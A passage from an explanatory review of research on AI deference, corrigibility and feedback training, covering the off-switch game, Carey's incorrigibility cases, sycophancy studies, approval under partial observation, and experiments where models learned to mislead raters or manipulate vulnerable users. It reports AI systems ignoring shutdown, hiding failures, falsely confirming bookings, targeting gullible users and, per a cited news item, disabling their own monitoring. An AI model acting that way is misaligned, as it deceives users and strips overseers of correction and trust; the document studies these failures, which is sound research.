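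The advantage can turn into a loss if the model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a plant assistant rates three pump speeds by output alone. The fastest speed is best if the supervisor wants more output and the slowest is best if the supervisor wants less, so the middle speed is never the best. But the top speed shakes the pipes, so the supervisor orders the middle one. The assistant can interpret this order only as a mistake, however often the supervisor repeats it.

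In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, AIs whose models lacked some relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than an AI that always obeys. AIs whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than an AI that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

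Misjudging how reliable the person is matters less for an AI that simply picks the values that best explain the person's orders. Such an AI will act the same whatever reliability it assumes, because a different assumption only scales all the estimated values up or down together. The AI in the off-switch example instead starts with its own expectation, an 80% chance that the action is good, and has to weigh the person's word against it, so a wrong p can change what it does.

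Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. The AI obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it works out which values would best explain that order alone, then checks whether those values would lead it to choose the action it was ordered to take. If the model is sound, they nearly always will. If they often fail to, the model is probably missing features, and the AI keeps obeying. In the simulations, this made AIs with missing features more useful and did not make the others less useful after the trial period. Milli and colleagues want AIs to eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but think they should err on the side of obedience for now.

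### When the AI is wrong about what people want

The check works only on errors that show up in the AI's own records. Suppose a plant assistant's software doesn't distinguish between closing a valve fully and closing it halfway. Each time the supervisor orders it fully closed, the assistant records "close the valve" and finds that it predicted this perfectly. When the trial period ends, it starts closing the valve halfway. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an error of this kind and adds that if the action the AI can't distinguish were shutting down, it could ignore shutdown orders permanently. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a setting in which an AI pursues a person's goals but only the person knows what they are.)

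Carey's main example is an AI with a sign error. The AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 to a person who doesn't mind its side effect and −50 to a person who does, and the two types of person are equally common. One AI in ten has the error and reads the −50 as +54. To that AI, the risky action looks better for both types of person, so nothing the person says can change its choice. In 5% of games, an AI with the error takes the risky action for a person who minds the side effect, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5 per game. The other 95% of games can't make up for this loss, because no one gains more than 2 in any game.

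Adding an off switch makes no difference if the AI decides whether to obey it, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty AI expects a value of at least 2 from continuing. The theorems about deference don't cover this case because they assume the AI's beliefs about the person's values are correct, apart from an uncertainty that the person can resolve.

A shutdown command that overrides the AI's choices works better. The person can order the safe action and shut down any AI that does something else, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty AI has a reason to avoid situations where the command works. Designers could reward the AI for shutting down, but if the reward is too large, even a sound AI will switch itself off. If the reward exactly matches what the AI expects to lose, the arrangement holds only as long as avoiding those situations leaves the AI worse off, and even a slight benefit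 from avoiding them makes it fail.

Carey constructed these cases by hand, so they aren't evidence of how often such errors would occur. They do show that a system has the least incentive to defer when its model of human values is wrong, which is when people most need it to defer. Carey proposes instead a shutdown module small enough to verify. It would work even if much of the rest of the system were faulty, and the AI would have a slight incentive to keep it.

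### Fully updated deference

An AI may also stop deferring once it can judge an action more accurately than the person can. In the off-switch game, the AI can learn about the action's value only from the person, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. Suppose the AI can instead investigate for itself and be wrong only 5% of the time. Acting on its own conclusion then has an expected value of 8 − 12 × 0.05 = 7.4, compared with 6.8 for asking a person who errs 10% of the time. An AI that expects to become this accurate next month already has a reason to avoid being shut down this month.

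This is the problem of fully updated deference, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and includes a short debate between MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game.

If the AI's conclusions really are 95% accurate, people have little reason to object, since 7.4 is better for them too. The danger is an AI that has finished learning and reached the wrong conclusion. The plant assistant in the previous section, for example, became almost certain that patches were better than repairs, when the opposite was true. It attributed the supervisor's occasional choice of a repair to error. If the supervisor now tells it to repair the valve, it can attribute that order to error too, and will hardly change its mind.

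Russell replies that an AI should never become certain of something false about human values, and could only become so if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero from the start. An AI with better initial beliefs would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even if the initial beliefs excluded people's true values but included something 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of what was possible, probably far more than they could achieve by themselves.

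Yudkowsky answers that an AI can stop asking before it is certain. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of looking, and it can predict that moment and protect itself beforehand. Yudkowsky also thinks that any learning rule people now know how to write would end up far from human values. An AI with a perfect rule would do the right thing, but it still wouldn't accept correction, so if the rule turned out to contain a mistake, people couldn't fix it afterwards.

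Their disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Research on reward inference suggests it could, because many different sets of values fit the same behavior, but the research lends less support to the idea that every error is a disaster. In Hong and colleagues' small experiments, the inferred values improved steadily as the model of the person improved. But Russell's 0.1% is an assumption about how small the remaining error would be, and nobody has shown how to guarantee it.

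Later work has mostly added conditions to the original result. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI might not value learning at all, or might doubt that it would learn people's actual preferences. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down whenever an attentive person would want it to, but only if, among other things, the agent knows what the person has observed and the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), too, an AI has the incentive to defer to humans only if its uncertainty is well-founded and its model of them is correct.

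Some researchers have therefore looked for designs that don't depend on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the AI separate objectives in strict order, with those that protect human control ranked above the task. Thornley proposes an AI that has no preference between longer and shorter runs. Such an AI could let its overseer switch it off even if it had a poor model of the overseer.

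### Giving a person's word too much weight

Language models often make the opposite mistake and defer to people who are wrong. How much an AI should defer depends on how sure it is and how reliable the other party is. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and a user who gets such questions right 60% of the time disagrees. If the user's judgment is independent of the model's, the model should now be 86% sure and keep its answer. If the correction comes instead from a reference work that is right 95% of the time, the model should be only 32% sure and change its answer.

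Factual sycophancy occurs when a model endorses a claim it would otherwise reject, because the user seems to believe it. The usual explanation is that training has taught the model to seek approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) suggests instead that models revise their answers in response to all sorts of claims in a conversation, which is generally useful, but give users' unsupported claims too much weight.

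One study tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). It took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models changed far more answers when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and they changed more the more accurate the source was said to be. They also followed an unsupported claim from the user more often than one from a neutral third party, so the user did have some special influence.

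To test whether the models were trying to please the user, the researchers told them in some trials that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false claim had about as much effect as before. This makes that motive less likely, though training on approval could still have given the models a habit of believing users.

A further comparison included questions that the models had first answered incorrectly, with the user or a credible source then suggesting the correct answer. A test of sycophancy alone would have strongly favored Opus 5, which adopted 21% of the user's suggestions, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of the suggestions from a credible source, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, so it resisted mistaken users partly because it resisted suggestions from any source.

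Reducing sycophancy tended to make models less responsive to credible sources too. System prompts that warned the four models against sycophancy had this effect. Shapira and colleagues also set 1,000 of the billions of weights in two small open models to zero, choosing ones that supported sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on general tests, but they accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, including corrections that were right. The researchers found no consistent sign that the same mechanism causes social sycophancy, such as excessive validation of a user's moral views.

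*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* tested how models respond when a user challenges their answers. Six older models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The user then told the model it was wrong regardless of its answer, so the challenge contained no information about the review. The models abandoned a correct answer in 13% to 27.5% of trials, depending on the model. On average, they did this about three times as often as they switched from a wrong answer to the right one. Asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers.

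The study reports an average accuracy loss of 6.3 percentage points, but its counts of changed answers imply a loss of about 13. The difference may arise because the baseline came from separate trials. By either figure, the models did worse after listening to the user, so an overseer who questions an AI's work to check it could make the work worse.

### How much an approval tells an AI

AI agents that write and run code often ask for permission before each risky step, which gives the user a veto much like the one in the off-switch game. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users don't approve everything,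 since they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

In a more revealing experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

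The off-switch numbers show that such an approval is weak evidence that an action is good. Suppose a person stops 13.6% of harmful actions and never stops a good one. Their approval raises the chance that an action is good from 80% to 82%. An AI that assumed the person misjudged 10% of harmful actions and 10% of good ones would be 97% sure after the same approval. A veto from this person would be conclusive, because they never stop a good action. The AI therefore needs separate error rates for approvals and vetoes, and the rate for mistaken approvals should rise as the session goes on.

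Asking this person yields about 4.5 points, compared with 4 for acting alone, so asking isn't worthwhile if each interruption takes away more than about half a point. Many users seem to find the interruptions too disruptive, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts switched off.

Even a considered approval covers only what the person had in mind. In a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, an earlier version of Anthropic's automated check let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but had treated something the user said earlier as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Giving an agent a task also doesn't mean approving everything it does along the way.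 *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) covers OpenAI's account of agents that weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

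## Training AI on approval from people who can be misled

A user who approves one bad command usually causes one bad result. But if developers train a model on such approvals, the model becomes more likely to repeat those commands for everyone who uses it.

Developers train on approval because it mostly tracks quality. But a rater's score is the quality of an answer plus the rater's error, and training reinforces high scores whether they come from quality or error. If the errors are random and vary as much as quality does, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average. Quality then rises half as fast as approval, which is wasteful but harmless.

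Rater errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. If raters reliably prefer confident answers, a confident tone earns approval even when the answer is wrong, and training can keep making answers sound more confident after it can no longer improve them. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Some of its answers happen to sound more confident, raters score them higher, and training makes such answers more common. When researchers call the resulting behavior deceptive, they usually mean that it leads people to false beliefs, not that the model has a motive.

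### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters make systematic errors when they cannot see some kinds of failure. Suppose assistant A completes 80% of its tasks, and its failures leave error messages in the log that raters read. Assistant B completes 70%, but its failures leave no trace, so every log looks like a success. Raters score A at 80% and B at 100%, and training on their scores selects B, even though it completes fewer tasks. Collecting more ratings would not correct the error, because raters still could not see B's failures.

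Under partial observation, the person judging an AI sees only part of what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training on approval leads to in this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They compare the real value of what an AI did with the value a rater would expect after seeing the log of its actions. The difference is called the overestimation error if the rater's figure is too high and the underestimation error if it is too low.

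Raters can also distort training by underestimating what an assistant did. Suppose an assistant installs software, a job worth 100 to the user, and a successful installation leaves nothing in the log. Raters who see an empty log think it equally likely that the assistant skipped the job, so they give it 50. The assistant could also print a long log that proves it did the work, but having to read the log lowers the value to the user by 20. Raters give that version 80, so training selects it.

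| Behavior | Real value | Raters' score | Overestimation | Underestimation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: failures show | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| B: failures don't show | 70 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Installs, empty log | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Installs, long log | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Lang and colleagues call B's behavior deceptive inflation. Compared with the best available policy, it raises both the average overestimation and the score. They call the long log overjustification, which means reducing underestimation while lowering real value. They compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

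They also prove that whenever training on approval passes over the best policies for a worse one, the worse one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple arithmetic. On average,

raters' score = real value + overestimation − underestimation

If the policy that training selects scores higher than the best policy but has a lower real value, its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation lower than the best policy's. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and that the same events always produce the same log. It doesn't show how often the best-looking policy and the best policy differ.

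More suspicious raters would help in some cases. Suppose every success now leaves a confirmation in the log. B's failures then leave an empty log, and raters have to guess whether the task failed. If they give an empty log v points out of 100, B's average score is 70 + 0.3v, which is higher than A's 80 whenever v is above 33. So raters would have to be at least two-thirds sure that an empty log meant failure before training favored A. Lang and colleagues simulated a similar choice, in which an agent could suppress error messages while installing software. The trained agent stopped suppressing them at just the level of suspicion their calculation predicted.

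But raters with the same suspicion would also penalize an assistant that really does produce no output when it succeeds, which would push it towards long logs. The right amount of suspicion depends on how often the assistant hides failures, and raters usually don't know that. If they knew exactly how an assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly, the average score they gave it would equal its real value.

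### Modeling what raters believe

Developers could change how the system interprets ratings instead of changing the raters. Lang and colleagues tested this on four small cases with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three cases, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the system could not infer from the ratings how much the rater minded the suppression.

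Lang and Forré developed the idea further in 2025, using their formula from the first section, which bases feedback on what a person believes happened. In one of their examples, an evaluator doesn't notice a security hole in a program. Suppose that, in such a case, the evaluator values a working program at 5 and a security hole at -8.

| Program | Has a hole? | Rater believes it has one? | Rating | Real value |
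| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | yes, an obvious one | yes | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | yes, a hidden one | no | 5 | −3 |

Ordinary training treats programs 1 and 3 as equally good. A system with information about what the rater believed can infer from programs 1 and 2 that a hole lowers the score by 8. It can then subtract 8 from the score of program 3, where the rater missed the hole, and so rate that program more accurately than the rater did.

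This depends on raters noticing holes at least some of the time, and on the system being right about what they noticed. If raters never notice holes, the ratings are consistent with any penalty for a hole. If the system wrongly assumes that the rater saw the hole in program 3, the penalty that best fits the ratings is only 4. A working program with a hole then seems to be worth 1, which is better than no program, so the system would deliver it.

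Nobody can list everything a rater believes about a complicated task, and beliefs differ between raters. Lang and Forré show that the belief model can be broader than the rater's actual beliefs, as long as it includes them and the feedback is varied enough. They suggest building one from a large pretrained network, which may already represent both what happened and what a person watching would conclude. This is speculative, because the network would have to represent the features people care about in a usable form and keep the facts separate from the person's beliefs about them. Lang and Forré ran no experiments on whether any network does this.

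The 2024 work proves that small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that a correct belief model would leave no ambiguity about those values. Where ambiguity remains, some values that fit the ratings can lead to worse behavior than ignoring the rater's beliefs would.

### The human simulator

A network that keeps the facts separate from a person's beliefs may still report the beliefs. In the diamond example from the first section, Christiano and colleagues worried that training would produce such a human simulator instead of the direct translator, since both can give the same answers during training.

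Whether training produces a simulator or a translator may depend on which is easier for a network to learn. A simulator has to reproduce how people draw conclusions from footage, while a translator has to find whatever in the AI's internal state corresponds to "the diamond is still there". The simulator could be simpler, because the AI may not organize its predictions around diamonds at all.

Researchers have looked for training rules that would penalize the simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for such ideas, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The simulator's answers depend only on the footage, while the translator's also depend on whatever else the AI has worked out. But a reporter could use the AI's internal state to randomly pick one of the situations that fit the footage, then answer as if it were real. If the footage suggested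 a 10% chance that the diamond was gone, the reporter would say "gone" about one time in ten, whether or not the diamond was really gone. Its answers would vary but reveal nothing beyond the footage. If simulating a person is much easier than translating, this trick is easier than translating too.

The argument covers what training could produce, not how often it does, but it identifies a weakness in any plan to solve partial observation by asking the AI what it did. If people reward answers they find believable, the answers may leave out the same problems that the ratings miss.

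### Approval without correctness

In 2024, two groups tested whether training on approval would teach language models to mislead. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators and two small open models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the process described in the first section. One of the models read a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other model wrote programs.

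Wen and colleagues trained the first model twice, once with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments and once with one based on ordinary users' preferences between chatbots. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

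| | Stories, reward from judgments of arguments | Stories, reward from chatbot preferences | Programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' outputs were hardly more often correct than before training. In the first column, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. They had not reduced their effort, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs.

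The trained model made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and their mistakes misled people far less often. They tried to catch the misleading programs with a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from a network's internal activity. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the misleading programs. The network may have contained nothing resembling an intention to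 deceive, or the probe may have missed it.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), reported serious problems with the story experiment. Neither reward model received the stories, so neither could determine which answer was right. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of each story. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories lacked enough information to answer the question. When the critics repeated the training, their model chose the same letter almost every time, whatever the question.

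Chandna and colleagues then gave a newer model and its reward model the full stories, and had the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's had stayed around 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. In the programming experiment, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

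In a reply published with an earlier version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the setup as an imitation of real judges, who often can't check a long document in the time they have. They also said that many companies cut texts short to save computing power. The first point is only partly convincing, because the reward models were given less to work from than the human evaluators they stood in for, who did have the stories, though only for three minutes.

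The human data are still evidence that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. But the setup made persuasion almost the only way to earn a higher reward. When a model can find the right answer and its reward depends on doing so, training on approval may well make it more accurate, as it did in the corrected version. The original figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary training misleads people, but they are more relevant to tasks where neither the model nor the rater can easily find the truth.

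### Learning which users to mislead

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. A conversation gives the model much more information about the user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) examines what happens when developers train a model on ratings from its users instead of paid raters.

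The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chat model that behaved well in nearly all of their tests. They prepared about 128,000 opening situations for four tasks. In each round, the model held short conversations with simulated users, played by other language models that also rated its replies. Training then made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely.

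| Task | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talking through a personal problem, as in therapy | support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | to encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | no mention of an error | to say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advising on a harmful first step, such as trying smoking | a user who took the step and enjoyed it | to leave out the risks |
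| Answering political questions | agreement | to agree with even extreme views |

The model learned these behaviors within a few rounds. The booking task involves partial observation, since the user can't see that the tool has failed.

In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy task, where many real people would value a difficult truth, so they split the users into a group that rewarded encouragement of their harmful wishes and a group that rewarded sound advice. The background text implied that users in the first group were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and that users in the second were independent. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and give appropriate advice to the others. It also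 did so in a variation where the text didn't describe anyone as gullible.

Some arithmetic shows why such a small group is enough. If each user approves only of the treatment they reward, giving everyone sound advice earns 98% approval and encouraging everyone earns 2%. Telling the groups apart earns 100%. The model doesn't even need to do this perfectly. If it recognizes all of the vulnerable users, it still gains approval overall as long as it mistakes no more than about 2% of the others for them. In effect, training gave the model an implicit human model of who could be swayed. (The next section covers what models infer about their users more generally.)

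Behavior this selective is hard to catch. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The model trained with that share of vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but not reliably. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead.

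The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, and the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning is weak evidence of a motive because it may not reflect how the model arrives at its replies, but it could reassure an overseer who read it.

### How much simulated users can show

An obvious objection to the experiment is that its users were simulated. The researchers told them what to reward, so the good ratings for harmful replies were expected. The researchers also admit that it was unrealistic for users in the smoking task to enjoy the harmful step. The experiment did show that a simple training method could lead the model to find these replies despite its safety training, and to reserve them for a small minority of users. Larger models of another family, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behavior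 from this kind of training.

Williams and colleagues answer that their results matter if even a small fraction of real users give such ratings. That seems right about incentives, but a developer would also need to know whether real conversations reveal who those users are. The simulated groups were written to differ, and real people don't divide so neatly. Williams and colleagues also relied on Wen and colleagues for evidence from real people, but the critique has weakened that support. Micah Carroll, joint first author of the user-feedback study, co-wrote the critique.

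Better evidence that real users' ratings can make a model behave worse came from an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

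Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. Measuring whether users like a model can't reveal much about flattery, because users like flattery. The trial measured the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, so it wasn't an independent check.

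The episode involved real users and a widely used product, so the basic concern no longer depends on simulations. Even Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI also did not say that the model had learned to pick out vulnerable users, so the evidence for that still comes from the 2024 simulations.

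### Preferences that change

An AI can win approval that doesn't reflect a user's real preferences, but it can also change the preferences themselves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that the usual alignment methods treat preferences as fixed, and can therefore reward an AI for changing what people want in ways those people wouldn't choose.

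Suppose a news app can show a user either long reports or short, angry clips. At first, the user gets 6 points of satisfaction a month from reports and 2 from clips. A month of clips changes the user's tastes, so that clips are then worth 9 points a month and reports only 3. A year of reports would give the user 72 points, and a year of clips would give 2 + 11 × 9 = 101. An app that maximizes the year's satisfaction therefore shows clips, even though a year of clips is worth only 24 points by the user's original tastes.

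This can happen without anyone making a mistake. The user sees every clip, rates each month sincerely, and at the end of the year prefers clips by 9 to 3. A user who got reports all year would just as sincerely prefer reports by 6 to 2. Knowing more about what the app did wouldn't settle which user to believe.

The app's best choice depends on how far ahead it plans. Over two months, reports score 12 points and clips score 11, but over three months, clips score 20 and reports score 18. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon can partly reduce the incentive to change people's tastes. It doesn't remove the incentive to exploit weaknesses people already have, since Williams and colleagues trained their models over only one or two turns of conversation. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and the models were not much more harmful. Their experiments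 therefore provide little evidence about slow changes in preferences.

Designers could instead have the app judge everything by the user's original tastes. That would rule out the clips, but also anything the user might have been glad to discover, such as music that takes a while to enjoy. Requiring the user's approval both before and after a change would also block many harmless changes. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when preferences can change. Each one either allowed influence that people wouldn't want or made the AI too cautious.

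## What language models assume about the person they are talking to

The chatbots in the user-feedback experiment learned to recognize users who would reward bad advice. Ordinary chatbots also infer things about their users, without that training. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The chatbot may give the rate for the euro, although the user never said where they live. If the user had mentioned Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing, it might have given the rate for the yen.

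Such guesses are often helpful, because people rarely spell out everything an answer depends on. But users can't see the guesses and may not notice when they are wrong. Accurate guesses carry a risk too. *Language Models Model Us* argues that an AI that could infer a lot about its listeners would be better able to deceive or manipulate them, since it could avoid losing their trust by saying things they find unbelievable.

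### How researchers read a model's picture of its user

The simplest method is to ask the model what it thinks about the user. Its answer may not match its behavior, so Choi and colleagues at the research organization Transluce also look for what they call a revealed belief. They add a request whose answer depends on the trait they are studying, such as where to renew a driver's license, and note which country the model assumes. They treat the model's behavior as the standard, even when the model is wrong about the user, because a model that mistakes someone for French will treat them as French. The request has to be chosen carefully, because when the researchers asked two Llama models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always female.

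Researchers use a probe to look for the same information in the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. Suppose the list has only two numbers, 2 and 1. A probe for "wants reassurance" might multiply the first by 0.5 and the second by −0.5 and add the results, for a score of 0.5. Researchers can also use the probe to change the activity. If they add 0.5 to the first number and subtract 0.5 from the second, the score rises to 1. This is called steering, which means adding a direction (here, 0.5 and −0.5) to a model's internal activity while it generates a reply. The score has to rise because the researchers chose the change to raise it, but if the reply also changes, the direction has some influence on the model's behavior.

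Choi and colleagues trained a more flexible reader, called a decoder. It is a copy of the language model that answers questions about another copy's internal activity, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" They tested it on conversations between real people and chatbots. For the smaller Llama model, the decoder identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. Both figures are low, but the decoder matched the gender implied by the model's own behavior 73% of the time. For the larger model, the decoder was right 47% of the time, and asking was right 26% or 6% of the time, depending on the question's format. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

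A decoder that read only one middle layer of the network was often accurate, but when the researchers used it to steer the model, the decoder's output changed and the model's behavior mostly did not. To change the behavior reliably, they had to use a decoder that read every layer at once.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the examples used to train it. Many studies plant a cue, such as a sentence stating the user's gender, at the start of a message. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang et al., 2026) found that probes trained on planted cues scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar messages but only about 0.4 on ordinary conversations. Probes trained on ordinary conversations scored about 0.7 on them. Part of the drop for the planted-cue probes may come from a difference in scoring, because in the ordinary conversations the right answer was whatever the model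 itself chose when asked a multiple-choice question about the user. Even so, a probe that scores almost perfectly on planted cues may misread real users.

Holmov and colleagues also averaged the user representations in three open models. This "default user" was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning, although the probes predicted only the last of these with high confidence. Only about 20% of each representation was specific to the user, and the rest was the same for everyone. The default probably reflects the real chat logs in the data, so these models may assume a different user in other settings.

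Steering these representations changed how often a model refused the same request. In a Llama model, steering changed the intended assumption in 78% of cases, but it also changed the model's answers about other traits in 37% of cases. An effect on behavior may therefore come from an assumption that nobody meant to change.

Reading a model's written reasoning is another option, but recent models seldom mention the user there. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities through Claude Code, which normally shows the model the account holder's email address. The tasks were unrelated to who was asking. When the user was presented as a well-known AI researcher or executive, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would, and it graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. These shifts are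 small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's reasoning mentioned recognizing the user in fewer than 1% of trials.

Earlier models mentioned the user more often in their reasoning. In a comparison of 24 models, Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning and the latest Claude and GPT models in less than 3%, although the effects on behavior remained. Gemini 3.5 Flash still mentioned the user in 63%. An overseer who relied on the reasoning would usually miss the effect, as would one who relied on a safety test that used only invented names.

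### What models assume about people who ask for advice

Cheng and colleagues, whose work on chatbots' unstated guesses came up in the first section, asked whether such guesses explain social sycophancy. Unlike the factual sycophancy discussed earlier, social sycophancy is the tendency to affirm people too readily when they ask about their own conduct, feelings or relationships.

In one study, researchers asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, to write down their assumptions about the author of a message. The smallest models could not do this consistently. The messages came from six datasets, three of which contained personal questions: requests for advice, descriptions of conflicts between people, and posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" in which the poster was in the wrong. The other three contained trivia questions, questions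 based on false beliefs about cancer, and ordinary conversations with chatbots.

In the first version of the task, the models wrote the three most likely descriptions of the user in their own words. On the personal questions, "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase, appearing in 12% to 16% of responses on average. For the Reddit posts, GPT-4o used it in 28% of responses and Gemini in 27%. Common phrases were "seeking confirmation" for the trivia questions and "emotional support" and "seeking reassurance" for the cancer questions. The phrases for ordinary conversations were mostly about creative writing.

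People agreed only moderately with these pictures of the user. For 90 messages, each model listed ten possible pictures, and annotators saw the first, fifth and tenth. They preferred the first more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. The task was hard because all the options were plausible, but the result doesn't suggest that the models can identify what each person wants.

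In the second version, the models scored nine possible assumptions from 0 to 1. Cheng and colleagues expected six of them to encourage sycophancy: that the user wants validation, emotional support, companionship or a sense of belonging, that the user is right, and that the user knows more about the situation than the model. They expected the other three to discourage it: that the user wants information, practical help or objectivity.

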